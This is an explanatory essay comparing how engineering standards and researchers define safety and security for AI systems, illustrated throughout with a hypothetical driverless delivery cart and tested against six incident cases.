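# Safety and security as separate requirements for AI systems

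## What do engineering standards mean by safety and by security?

Engineering standards require both safety and security of machines, software and systems that use artificial intelligence (AI). Safety concerns the harm a system can do to people, property and the environment. Security concerns protecting a system, and the valuable things it holds or controls, from people who deliberately attack or abuse it. Standards bodies distinguish the two terms, which everyday English often treats as near-synonyms, but they have written several definitions of each that do not quite agree.

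A driverless delivery vehicle can cause harm in both ways. Suppose an electric cart carries parcels along residential streets. A neural network (a program trained on labelled images) identifies pedestrians, cyclists and signs in the cart's camera footage, and control software steers and brakes accordingly. One evening the network misses a pedestrian in a dark coat and the cart hits him, although every part was working and nobody had interfered. On another day someone sticks tape on a stop sign, the network mistakes it for a speed limit sign, and the cart rolls into a junction and hits a cyclist. The victims may have the same injuries, and both collisions involve weaknesses the engineers left in the system, but only in the second did a person exploit one.

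### Standards and requirements

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out how to make, test, name or manage something, after the interested parties have agreed on it. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Most of the definitions below come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), worldwide federations of national standards bodies that publish many documents jointly. Their central document on safety is *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51. ISO and IEC wrote it for the committees that write other standards, so its vocabulary appears in fields as different as lifts and medical devices.

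A requirement is a stated condition that the system must meet. Drafters conventionally mark it with "shall" and keep "should" for recommendations. ISO/IEC Guide 51 advises committees to express safety requirements as verifiable performance, with a characteristic and a value, rather than as a description of a design. Its example, which also suits the delivery cart, is a stopping distance in metres for a mobile machine that travels at 20 km/h. A tester can measure that distance, but "the vehicle shall have good brakes" gives the tester nothing to measure. "The vehicle shall have disc brakes" rules out other solutions without guaranteeing a short stop. The guide also says that committees should list the risks the requirements are meant to control and describe in detail how to verify compliance.

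The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an unaltered reissue of the ISO/IEC technical report TR 24028 of 2020, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification is evidence that a system meets its specified requirements. Validation is evidence that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. A cart can pass every test of its specified stopping distance and still be unsuitable for a street where children play between parked cars.

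### Harm, hazard and risk

ISO/IEC's safety vocabulary defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The cart's moving mass is a hazard, and so is its battery, which can catch fire. The definition of a hazard doesn't mention intent, so a source of harm is a hazard whether an accident or a malicious person sets it off.

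Risk combines two quantities, how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. Guide 51 breaks the probability down further, into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm once the event has begun. The guide prescribes no formula, but simple multiplication shows how the parts work together. Assume, with invented figures, that one cart meets 200 pedestrians a day at crossings, that its network misses one pedestrian in a million, and that half of those it misses cannot get out of the way:

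200 × 0.000001 × 0.5 = 0.0001 collisions per cart per day.

That is one collision in 10,000 days for a single cart, or about one every ten days for a fleet of 1,000. Risk also depends on severity, and whether a collision causes a bruise or a death depends largely on the cart's mass and speed. Halving the speed would lower the severity and also the probability, since more people would have time to step aside, whereas a better network would lower only the probability.

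### Why "safe" does not mean free of risk

ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, and a system is safe when its risks stay at or below that level. ISO/IEC say it is a misunderstanding to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. They also discourage using the word merely as a label, because buyers may read it as a guarantee. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet" and "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering".

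No product can be absolutely safe, because every product includes hazards and some residual risk (the risk that remains after all protective measures) always stays. A delivery cart could avoid all risk of collision only by staying in the depot, and even there its battery could catch fire. ISO and IEC therefore have committees weigh the ideal of absolute safety against what is achievable, along with the demands on the product, its suitability for its purpose and the cost. They also want the tolerable level of risk reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes improvement affordable. A cart can therefore become unsafe without changing. For example, once a cheap sensor can detect pedestrians in the dark, society may stop tolerating carts that lack one.

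Other definitions of safety use the same threshold. The first edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51 defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and the current edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. The *safety* entry (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines it as "freedom from unacceptable risk to the outside" and notes that many languages other than English have only one word for safety and security. In its vocabulary for electrical energy storage, the IEC adds that committees should define intolerable risk case by case.

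Car makers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. BSI (2023), the British national standards body, reproduces one such definition from a 2019 ISO specification, ISO/PAS 21448, which ISO has since turned into a full standard. In that definition, the unreasonable risk comes from "functional insufficiencies of the intended functionality" or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A functional insufficiency is a limit on what the system can do even when nothing has failed, as with the pedestrian in the dark coat. Specialists distinguish this from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. Any variant of "absence of risk" in a standard therefore means the absence of risk above the level we accept.

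Guide 51 describes safety in two slightly different ways. Its formal definition depends on how large the risk is, while its explanatory clause describes "safe" as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". A hazard that nobody has recognised can still pose an intolerable risk, and under the formal definition the system is then unsafe, whatever its makers believe. The formal definition is the better guide for AI because unrecognised hazards are normal for a neural network, whose failures may appear only on streets unlike those in its training images. ISO and IEC also warn committees that a lack of past incidents does not necessarily imply a low risk.

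### The risk loop

To bring a risk down to the tolerable level, ISO/IEC prescribe a procedure that engineers repeat for each hazard. In outline:

identify hazards → estimate the risk → evaluate it against the tolerable level → if it is too high, reduce it and estimate again

For the delivery cart the steps would run roughly as follows.

1. Identify the users and everybody else whom the cart may affect. Few of them are customers; most are passers-by, some of them small children or people with poor sight.
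2. Establish the intended use and the reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that predictable human behaviour makes likely. Children will try to ride on the cart. Customers will overload it.
3. Identify the hazards at every stage of the product's life, from installation to disposal. Collisions belong to daily operation, crushed fingers to repair, battery fires to storage and scrapping as well.
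4. Estimate each risk from its severity and probability, and evaluate it by asking whether it exceeds the tolerable level.
5. If it does, reduce it, and go back to the estimate. Stop when the remaining risk is tolerable.

The risk has to be estimated again after a protective measure is added because the measure can itself cause harm. For example, if the cart's emergency stop triggers at every shadow, the cart may be hit from behind. ISO and IEC ask drafters of standards to take care that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable risk.

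They also rank the measures by priority. Designers first change the system itself, for instance by making the cart lighter and slower. They add guards and protective devices, such as a soft bumper or a stop button, only if those changes are not enough. Instructions and warnings come last and may not substitute for the other measures. The guide bases this order on experience, which shows that a design feature tends to keep working, whereas guards fail or people bypass them, and users ignore instructions. Bystanders such as the pedestrian in the dark coat never receive the instructions at all.

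The guide allows either a standards committee or the manufacturer to carry out this loop. A committee can do it in advance for specific, known hazards, so that a manufacturer who meets the resulting standard has dealt with them. Otherwise, the manufacturer identifies the hazards and does the assessment. A committee can anticipate most of what may go wrong with a ladder, but it would struggle to list what a learned image classifier will get wrong, so much of the work for systems like the cart falls to the company that builds them.

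The foreseeable misuse in step 2 resembles a security problem, but it belongs to safety. Although the supplier did not intend the child to be on the cart, safety standards still treat her behavior as something to expect. Standards use separate security terms for a thief who jams the cart's radio link to steal the parcels.

### Asset, threat, vulnerability, attack

Security protects assets. TR 24028, in the text issued by the Bureau of Indian Standards, defines an asset as "anything that has value to a stakeholder". Its list of assets specific to AI includes training data, the trained model, the product that contains the model and the computing resources that run it. A company's reputation is also an asset. The cart's assets would also include the parcels, the customers' addresses and the cart's ability to obey its operator.

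A threat is a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm systems, organisations or individuals. In practice it is usually a person or group with an aim and some ability to pursue it. A vulnerability is a weakness in an asset, or in a control that protects it, which a threat can exploit. The report has no entry for "attack", but in these terms an attack is an attempt to exploit a vulnerability. In the jammed radio link example, the thief is the threat, the parcels are the asset, and the vulnerability is that the cart stands still and unlocks its lid when it loses contact.

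Machine-learning systems have the ordinary weaknesses of computers, and TR 24028 describes three further forms of attack on them. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model behaves badly. Models that keep learning from new data while connected to the internet are especially exposed. In model stealing, the attacker sends the model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. In an adversarial attack, the attacker slightly alters the model's input, for example by modifying a traffic sign in front of an autonomous vehicle. The report describes an arms race over adversarial inputs, in which stronger attacks often defeat new defences within weeks. It adds that adversarial attacks are hard to generalise and rely on close knowledge of the network's internal structure, which production systems usually conceal.

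If someone copies the cart's model, the cart drives exactly as before and nobody is injured. The copying is still a security failure, because the owner has lost something of value.

### The definitions compared

Definitions of security vary more than those of safety because they come from different trades. The oldest concern in computing is information security, which ISO/IEC 27000, the vocabulary for managing it, defines as preserving confidentiality (only authorised people can read the information), integrity (it is accurate and complete) and availability (authorised users can get it when they need it). The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 5723, *Trustworthiness* (2022), repeats that definition and adds a broader one of security in general, based on resistance to hostile acts.

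The same specification, TS 5723, also defines safety, adapting its wording from an older standard for software life cycles, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207. The older standard described safety as an expectation that a system will not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. TS 5723 replaced "expectation that a system" with "property of a system such that it". Under the new wording, safety depends on the system itself rather than on people's expectations, which may be mistaken.

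The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew on TS 5723 for its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. The framework lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. It adopts the wording of TS 5723 for "safe". It describes secure systems as those that maintain confidentiality, integrity and availability through protection mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Resilient systems can withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, whether or not an attacker causes them.

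| Document | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, Guide 51 (2014) | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | no definition |
| ISO/IEC, TS 5723 (2022) | a "property of a system": under defined conditions it does not lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment | resistance of a system to "intentional, unauthorized act(s) designed to cause harm or damage" to it |
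| ISO/IEC 27000 (2018), as repeated by ISO/IEC | not covered in this entry | information security: "preservation of confidentiality, integrity and availability of information" |
| ISO/PAS 21448 (2019), as reproduced by BSI | "absence of unreasonable risk" from functional insufficiencies or foreseeable misuse | not covered in this entry |
| TR 24028 (2020), as issued by the Bureau of Indian Standards | "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" | "degree to which a product or system protects information and data" so that access matches authorisation |
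| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | "safe": as in TS 5723 | "secure and resilient": keeps confidentiality, integrity and availability; withstands unexpected adverse events |

The definitions of safety in Guide 51 and the automotive standard contain a threshold, expressed as "not tolerable" and "unreasonable", but none of the definitions of security does. "Degree" in TR 24028 allows for more or less security but doesn't specify how much is enough. The safety definition in TS 5723 also lacks an explicit threshold. It relies on "defined conditions", so much depends on who defines them. For example, a manufacturer who declares the cart fit for dry roads in daylight has narrowed the conditions in which it must endanger nobody.

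### The AI vocabularies

The main AI vocabulary standard does not settle what safety and security mean. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (22989, 2022) names both in its introduction among the properties buyers can use to compare AI products. Its chapter on trustworthiness has separate headings for robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, explainability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness, but none for safety or security. Jeon's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working table for the ISO/IEC committee on AI, maps the terms in twenty of the committee's published and draft documents. It has no entry for either word under 22989. It has entries for safety from two other documents, and for security only from TR 24028. The committee seems to have regarded both as terms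 that belong to older fields, and to have concentrated on terms whose meanings AI had made uncertain.

TR 24028 takes its definitions of safety and risk from different sources, and the two fit together badly. Its definition of safety comes word for word from Guide 51. Its definition of risk comes from ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, where risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and may be positive or negative. Combined, they define safety as freedom from intolerable effects of uncertainty on objectives, so a delivery company that misses its sales target would have a safety problem. This is plainly not the intended meaning, since the chapter on safety returns to Guide 51 and to hazards. That chapter also widens harm to include intangible damage to social and cultural environments, which the glossary's definition of harm leaves out.

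Its definition of security also has a gap. The definition comes from the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, a model of software quality, and concerns access to data. The modified traffic sign appears in the report under "AI specific security threats", but the person who alters the sign doesn't gain access to any data.

ISO and IEC confirmed Guide 51 without revision in July 2025, according to the catalogue record for ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), so the definition on which the safety vocabulary is based has not changed. TS 5723 remains in its 2022 edition, as the entry for ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) shows. Only the AI vocabulary is being expanded. National bodies' voting on a first amendment, which covers generative AI, closed in November 2025, according to the record for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology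 — Amendment 1*. Work on a second amendment began in October 2025, according to *Information technology*, a project notice from DIN, the German standards body.

### The quality models

Software engineers also meet both words in quality models, which are checklists of the characteristics a good product should have. Customers and developers use them to check that their requirements are complete. The current general model, ISO/IEC 25010, was published in November 2023 and has nine characteristics, according to its catalogue entry (ISO/IEC, 2023). Security was already one of the characteristics in the 2011 edition. The 2023 edition added safety, according to the foreword in the Bureau of Indian Standards text.

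Safety and security now appear separately in the same list, and arc42, a documentation project for software architects, gives the subdivisions of each. Security covers confidentiality, integrity, non-repudiation (nobody can later deny an action), accountability, authenticity and resistance. Safety covers operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. Operational constraint keeps the cart within safe limits when it meets a hazard, for instance by capping its speed on ice. Fail safe brings it to a controlled stop when a camera fails. Safe integration concerns what happens when the cart becomes part of something larger, such as a lift or a warehouse. The list has no mention of injury under security or of an opponent under safety.

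ISO/IEC 25059, the model for AI systems, appeared on 28 June 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023), nearly five months before the general model gained its safety heading. This may explain why the AI model, as summarized by arc42, adds robustness under reliability and "intervenability" under security, but nothing under safety. Intervenability is a person's ability to step in while the system is running. For the cart, that would mean a remote operator halting it before it reaches a junction, which most engineers would call a safety measure.

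The European version of the draft second edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, completed its public enquiry on 12 March 2026 and is planned for publication in July 2027. A draft of the companion standard on measuring quality (ISO/IEC, 2026) lists the new safety characteristic with all five subdivisions.

### A state, a property, a resistance, a preservation

Each of these definitions names something bad and describes a system that keeps it away, but they differ in what kind of thing they take safety or security to be. Freedom from intolerable risk is a state, which can hold today and lapse tomorrow if the streets, the users or society's tolerance change. A property in the sense of TS 5723 belongs to the system and can be tested for under the defined conditions. Resistance has meaning only against somebody, and a lock that stops a teenager may not stop a burglar. Preservation concerns whether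 certain qualities of information are still intact, whoever or whatever might damage them. If a flood destroys the delivery company's only server, the customer records are no longer available and information security has failed, though nobody attacked, whereas under the resistance definition in TS 5723 the same flood is not a security matter.

Whether the taped stop sign is a safety problem, a security problem or both can depend on the definitions used. Guide 51 defines safety without regard to the origin of the risk, so the cart is unsafe if misread signs make collisions intolerably likely, whether or not tape caused the misreading. Under the TS 5723 definition of safety, the answer depends on whether the defined conditions include defaced signs. The taping is intentional and unauthorised, as the TS 5723 definition of security requires, but that definition refers to harm to the system, and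 the person who taped the sign may have wanted to hurt the cyclist with an undamaged cart. Confidentiality, integrity and availability are little more help, because nobody read, changed or blocked the cart's data. The camera recorded the taped sign accurately, and the network misclassified it.

A broader working definition of security avoids the difficulty. If security means protecting a system and its assets against intentional, unauthorised acts, then the cart's correct behaviour on the road is an asset, and the tape is an attack on it. The collision with the cyclist then concerns safety, because it is a harm whose risk has to be tolerable, and also security, because it results from an act that the cart should have withstood.

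## Is security a means to safety, or does the difference lie elsewhere?

Standards mostly define safety as a condition (freedom from intolerable risk) and security as something closer to an activity, such as resisting attacks or preserving secrets. This wording suggests that safety is a goal and security is a means of reaching it. Other writers distinguish the two by intent, with safety covering accidents and security covering malice. Still others distinguish them by direction, with safety covering harm a system does to its surroundings and security covering harm the surroundings do to the system. All three accounts classify a stair rail as safety and a burglar alarm as security, but they disagree about harder cases.

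### The goal-and-means argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Safety is a condition.
2. Security is protection against attackers, through measures such as locks, passwords and encryption.
3. People want protective measures for the sake of some condition that the measures bring about.
4. An attack can make a system dangerous, so protecting the system against attack helps to make it safe.

Safety and security therefore belong to different categories, and security is a means to safety. On this view, asking whether a delivery cart is safe or secure is like asking whether a person is healthy or vaccinated.

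ControlGlobal's *Safety and Security* (2010), a trade article, bases the argument on dictionary definitions. Merriam-Webster defines safety as the condition of being free from harm or risk, and one of its definitions of security is "measures taken to guard against espionage or sabotage, crime, attack or escape". A weakness in security therefore increases risk, which reduces safety. The article also calls safety and security directly proportional, which is too strong, because encrypting the cart's customer list makes the cart more secure without changing how likely it is to hit a pedestrian. The dictionary is also a weak basis for the argument, because its primary definition of security is a state of being free from danger, which is nearly the same as its definition of safety.

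Computer scientists reached a similar position through the concept of dependability, which Jean-Claude Laprie introduced in the 1980s to bring reliability, availability, safety and security under one heading. A system is dependable if people can justifiably rely on its service. Rushby (1993), in *Critical System Properties*, reports that the glossary that grew out of this work describes safety as the absence of catastrophic failures and security in terms of preventing unauthorised access to information. Like the standards, the glossary therefore makes safety a condition and security an activity. Jonsson and Olovsson, in *Security in a Dependability Perspective*, went further and proposed a concept of security with only preventive characteristics. But the glossary also lists both safety and security as attributes of dependability, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they belong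 to different categories.

### Safety needs protection too

Safety engineers build their own protective devices, most of which are not meant to stop attackers. Rushby describes three types. A lock-in keeps a system in safe states, a lockout keeps it out of hazardous ones, and an interlock controls the order of events. For example, an interlock switch cuts the current when someone opens the door to high-voltage equipment.

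Software can do the same job. Rushby borrows an example from software safety specialist Nancy Leveson, about a program that protects a nuclear reactor. The program compares readings such as temperature and pressure with their limits, marks those beyond their limits as "tripped", and shuts the reactor down if certain combinations trip. The safer way to write it is to start with every reading marked as tripped and clear each one only after finding it within its limit. If the program stalls, the reactor shuts down unnecessarily, which loses electricity production but hurts nobody. The more obvious way is to start with every reading marked as normal and check them one by one. If that program stalls halfway, any dangerous readings it hasn't reached are still marked as normal, and the reactor may keep running.

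*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends this kind of protection for systems that use machine learning. Engineers cannot yet explain in detail how a trained network works, so they cannot have much confidence in the network itself, but they can add a simpler device, a guard or monitor, to check its behaviour as it runs. A reactor's protection system already works this way. It uses a few measurements of flow, temperature and pressure to keep the core within safe limits, without a detailed picture of what happens inside. A guard for the delivery cart might measure the distance to the nearest object and apply the brakes below two metres, however the network had classified the object.

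Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, includes both the goal and the means in his account of safety. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", then offers a more affirmative description that replaces "freedom from" with "protection from". He explains that the two are interwoven because the protection is meant to produce the freedom. He builds his paper on the first definition, but the second also describes safety, and it mentions no attacker.

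Security likewise has its own conditions. An early model of military computer security, by David Bell and Leonard La Padula, allows a program to read only data at or below its own level of classification, and to write only at or above it. These rules are meant to maintain a condition in which no secret reaches a person without the clearance to see it. A security kernel enforces them. It is a small piece of trusted software that checks every attempt to read or write, protects itself from tampering, and cannot be bypassed. Rushby calls such a kernel essentially a lock-in for secure states. He also suggests that safety engineering methods would work for security if engineers treated the disclosure of a secret as the accident to avoid.

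So each word covers both a condition and the protection that brings it about. Someone could defend the goal-and-means view by reserving "safety" for all the conditions and "security" for all the measures. Under those definitions, which no standard uses, the emergency stop on a lathe would be a security measure and a well-kept secret would be a form of safety.

### Security serves other ends

Step 4 of the argument shows at most that some security serves safety, but much security has other purposes. Rushby describes secure systems as those that people can trust to keep secrets and safeguard privacy, and preventing disclosure was traditionally the main concern. Commercial security often aims to prevent fraud rather than protect anyone's health. For example, Rushby summarises a 1987 model by David Clark and David Wilson in which different people must authorise the separate parts of a transaction,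 so that the employee who approves a purchase is not the one who chooses the supplier.

AI systems also have valuable secrets. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, list attacks that reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. The company that owns the delivery carts would also want to keep its network's weights (the learned numbers that determine what the network does) from a competitor, even if the competitor's carts would drive safely with them.

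One way to defend the view that security is a means to safety is to broaden the definition of safety to include secrecy. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, a set of slides on autonomous systems, Koopman (2025) considers the car industry's "absence of unreasonable risk" too weak a definition. His own definitions start from loss, which is any adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself and harmful effects on society. A copied set of weights could count as a loss, which would make keeping the weights secret a safety measure. But the claim that security is a means to safety becomes less informative as the definition broadens, because if safety covers every loss that anyone minds, even good bookkeeping is a means to it.

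A better reply is that theft can lead to injury later. Whoever steals a model's weights may remove its safeguards and put it to dangerous use. For some models this is the main reason to guard the weights, and in those cases security is a means to safety. But the risk of injury depends on the model and the thief, and a company can have good reason to guard its weights even when neither makes injury likely.

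Safety and security can also conflict. Suppose a computer handles both secret and unclassified work. An urgent secret task would normally interrupt everything else, but the unclassified programs can notice the interruptions, and a malicious program could encode a secret in their timing. Rushby points out that the strictest form of security might therefore deny the urgent task full use of the processor. If designers valued secrecy only as a means to safety, they would drop this restriction whenever the urgent task protected people. In practice they face a trade-off, because they value secrecy for its own sake.

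The goal-and-means view is true only in a weaker form. Protection against attackers is one means to safety, and sometimes an indispensable one, as a later section explains. But the same protection also serves privacy, secrecy and honest accounts, and safety has many other means, such as a lighter cart or a better camera. The view describes how security and safety are often connected, but it doesn't explain what makes a protective measure a *security* measure, since an emergency stop protects people just as a password does.

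### Accident or malice

The most common answer is that security measures protect against somebody who intends harm. Habli, for example, classes unintended harm as a safety accident or incident, and harm that somebody intended and caused maliciously as a security event. He adds that a surgeon's cut is neither, because the surgeon intends it but the expected benefit may justify it. Weapons raise a similar difficulty, which Rushby avoids by counting only unplanned destruction, such as a missile exploding in storage, as a mishap.

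Lin and colleagues write the same line into a pair of definitions. AI safety is the property of avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security is the property of withstanding *intentional* attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. To detect accidental errors on the way, Alice adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can calculate from the message m:

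S = CRC(m)

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) is a common type of checksum. When Bob receives a message m′, he recalculates the checksum and accepts the message only if CRC(m′) = S.

A much simpler checksum, the last digit of the sum of the digits, shows where this fails. Suppose the control centre sends the cart a speed limit of 15 km/h. The digits add up to 6, so it transmits "15, 6". If noise on the radio link turns the 15 into 45, the digits add up to 9, and the cart rejects the message. An attacker who wants the cart to speed sends "45, 9", and the cart accepts it. Real checksums use more complex calculations, but an attacker can forge them just as easily because the method is public. To protect the message from Eve, the attacker, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on a secret key k that she shares with Bob. Eve can alter m but cannot work out the matching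 S without k.

The example works well because noise and Eve may produce exactly the same wrong message, but only Eve would adjust the checksum to hide the change. A message authentication code detects noise as well as forgery, so one measure can serve both safety and security, a complication that Lin and colleagues do not explore.

The distinction between accidental and malicious harm was used to separate safety from security before it was applied to AI. In *Common Concepts Underlying Safety, Security, and Survivability Engineering* (2003), Donald Firesmith of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute defined safety as the degree to which an organisation prevents, reduces and responds to accidental harm, and security as the degree to which it does the same for malicious harm. The two professions also developed along this line. Paul (2015) writes in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety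 (S4S)* that safety engineering traditionally left out malevolent behaviour, until attacks such as those of 11 September 2001 and Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged industrial equipment, changed this.

Defining the difference by intent has several weaknesses, though. One is that "intent" can refer to the act or to the harm. Suppose the cart's network fails to recognise four stop signs. The wind has blown a plastic bag over one, a teenager has put a band's sticker on another, a resident who dislikes the carts has covered a third so that they will get lost, and somebody who wants a crash has taped over the last. The teenager acted deliberately and without permission but didn't mean to hurt anyone. Under Habli's wording, the sticker is a safety matter because security requires intended harm, but a definition based on intentional, unauthorised acts makes it a security matter. The resident's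 case is even harder to classify, because she meant to disrupt a service but not to injure anybody.

The engineers who design the cart cannot use the line to sort such failures in advance, either. The network will misread the sign in all four cases, and an investigator may never learn who applied the sticker or why. Habli mentions stickers on stop signs when he discusses how brittle AI is to small, irrelevant changes in its surroundings, not when he discusses malice.

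A more serious problem is that excluding malice from safety contradicts the ISO/IEC definition, which disregards the origin of a risk. Lin and colleagues say that an autonomous vehicle might be safe under normal conditions and yet open to remote hacking. That is consistent with their definition of safety, but under the ISO/IEC definition a vehicle isn't safe if hackers are likely enough to crash it.

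Safety engineers take hostile people into account. Bloomfield and Rushby say that AI safety must consider harm from rogue users as well as from faults inside the system. Koopman holds that a safety case for an autonomous system (the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use) is incomplete without an explanation of who or what prevents intentional abuse.

Finally, whether a harm is deliberate is a poor guide to who should be responsible for a protective measure. Lin and colleagues compare AI systems to buildings. They classify sprinklers, the analogue of an emergency shutdown, as safety measures, and backup generators as security measures, because generators keep a system running during an attack. But sprinklers work equally well against arson and accidental fires, and most backup generators start because of storms rather than attacks.

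### Outward or inward

Bloomfield and Rushby instead distinguish safety from security by the direction of harm. They write that, in the classical usage of critical systems, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its environment, and security concerns the harm the environment may do to the system. Trail of Bits' *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* similarly describes the aim of safety as preventing a system from harming its environment.

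This distinction is attractive because an investigator can trace the direction of harm from the physical facts, without having to determine what the person with the tape intended. It also explains why a copied model is a security failure even when nobody is hurt, as long as the system's owner counts as part of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby call the symmetry interesting but immediately add that security attacks can also harm the environment.

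In *此安全非彼安全*, a proposal to give Chinese engineers separate words for safety and security, Zhao (2026) takes up the line and calls it "not a complete definition". The two directions form a loop. A cyberattack (inward) can disable a train's brakes, and the train then harms its surroundings (outward). In the other direction, a feature added for safety, such as an emergency maintenance password, gives attackers a new way in. Zhao's own security question is whether *threats* in the environment will harm the system, but his list of threats consists mainly of attackers and what they do, which implicitly brings intent back into the distinction.

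Zhao has a good reason to do this, because direction alone gives some odd results. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory. The environment is then harming the system, yet engineers treat this as a reliability problem, not a security threat. Engineers also assume the largest credible tsunami when they design a nuclear plant, for safety reasons, because a damaged reactor can harm the people around it. By direction alone, this could be security, because the wave harms the plant, or safety, because the damaged plant can then harm its neighbours.

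Some harm affects only the system. Rushby notes that engineers who build deep-space probes use "safety" to mean preserving the spacecraft. One of their rules required two of a probe's radio transmitters to switch on either less than 30 seconds apart or more than six minutes apart. Such a rule protects the probe, since there are no people nearby to harm. Koopman's definition of loss likewise includes damage to the system itself.

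Direction also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, and people can disagree about that. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers often draw it too tightly, around the equipment or the algorithm, and leave out the people who operate it. If the boundary includes a car's driver, a crash that injures only the driver harms part of the system and nothing outside it. The same crash harms the system's surroundings if the boundary includes only the car, because the driver is then part of those surroundings.

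An older version of the idea avoids some of this by separating direct harm from indirect harm. In *On the Meaning of Safety and Security* (1992), Alan Burns, John McDermid and John Dobson described a safety-critical system as one whose failure could harm us directly, and a security-critical system as one whose failure could help others to harm us. The boundary matters less here, because people suffer the harm in both cases and the difference is whether someone else must act between the failure and the injury. This distinction fits stolen weights well if the thief intends to misuse them, but it fits the taped stop sign badly, because the attacker acts before the failure and the cart then hits the cyclist directly.

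### Six cases

The three accounts are easier to compare when the details of each case are fixed. In the first case, the cart misreads a "slow down" sign in fog (an example adapted from Habli) and hits a pedestrian. In the second, someone tapes over a stop sign so that the network will misread it, and the cart hits a cyclist. In the third, the driver of a car with a driving assistant trusts it too much, stops watching the road and crashes. In the fourth, someone plants mislabelled pictures in the cart's training data so that the finished network overlooks some cyclists. In the fifth, a competitor copies the network's weights and uses them in its own carts. In the sixth, a storm cuts the power to the control centre, and all the carts stop where they are, some in traffic.

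| Case | Goal and means | Accident or malice | Outward or inward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign misread in fog | safety: the cart misses the goal, and no measure against attack plays a part | safety | safety: the cart harms a pedestrian |
| Sign altered to mislead the network | both: a measure against attack fails and the cart misses the goal | security | both: someone misleads the cart, and the cart harms a cyclist |
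| Driver overtrusts an assistant | safety | safety | safety if the driver counts as outside the system, otherwise unclear |
| Poisoned training data | both: a measure fails, and the risk to cyclists rises | security | security at first, and safety as well once the cart hits someone |
| Stolen weights | no clear place: a measure fails, but the carts are as safe as before | security | security, though the carts themselves are undamaged |
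| Power cut in a storm | safety: stopped carts endanger traffic | safety | both: the storm disables the carts, and the carts endanger traffic |

The fog is the only case with the same unqualified answer in every column. The accounts also agree on the overtrusting driver, unless we draw the boundary around car and driver together. Lin and colleagues take the same view of a user who relies in good faith on a chatbot's wrong medical advice. The user's trust is foreseeable and not hostile, so the harm is a safety issue.

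Distinguishing safety from security by intent puts both the altered sign and the poisoned data under security. That is correct but incomplete, because an injury that puts a cyclist in hospital is also a safety failure in the ordinary sense of the word, and a safety engineer who ignored it because someone had caused it deliberately would be neglecting the job. If an employee had mislabelled the same pictures by mistake, the network would overlook the same cyclists, but the case would then be classified under safety.

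The goal-and-means view cannot explain why someone locked away the weights that were later stolen, because it would need a safety goal that the lock served, and here there is none. The power cut is a problem for the direction line, which classifies part of a thunderstorm's effects as a security matter. If a saboteur had cut the cable, the intent line would change its answer from safety to security, while the other two answers would stay the same because the same carts would have stopped.

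### Why no single line sorts every case

The three accounts conflict because they rely on different features of an incident, and these features vary independently. Intent and direction, for example, combine in four ways. An accident can do harm outward, as in the fog, or inward, as when the storm disables the carts. Malice can also work inward, as with the stolen weights, or outward through the system, as with the altered sign. A single choice between "safety" and "security" cannot distinguish all four. Classifying by intent and classifying by direction give the same result for outward accidents and inward malice, the usual examples of the difference, but different results for inward accidents and outward malice.

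Ludovic Piètre-Cambacédès and Claude Chaudet used this independence in their 2010 SEMA framework, whose name combines "system–environment" with "malicious–accidental". They crossed the two distinctions and added the possibility that a system harms itself, which gave six named cells. For instance, they called withstanding accidents from outside "robustness" and withstanding attacks from outside "defence". Engineers can use the framework to state which cells they mean by "safety" and "security", though it doesn't prescribe which cells either word should cover. Two industries can then discover that they have been using the same word for different things.

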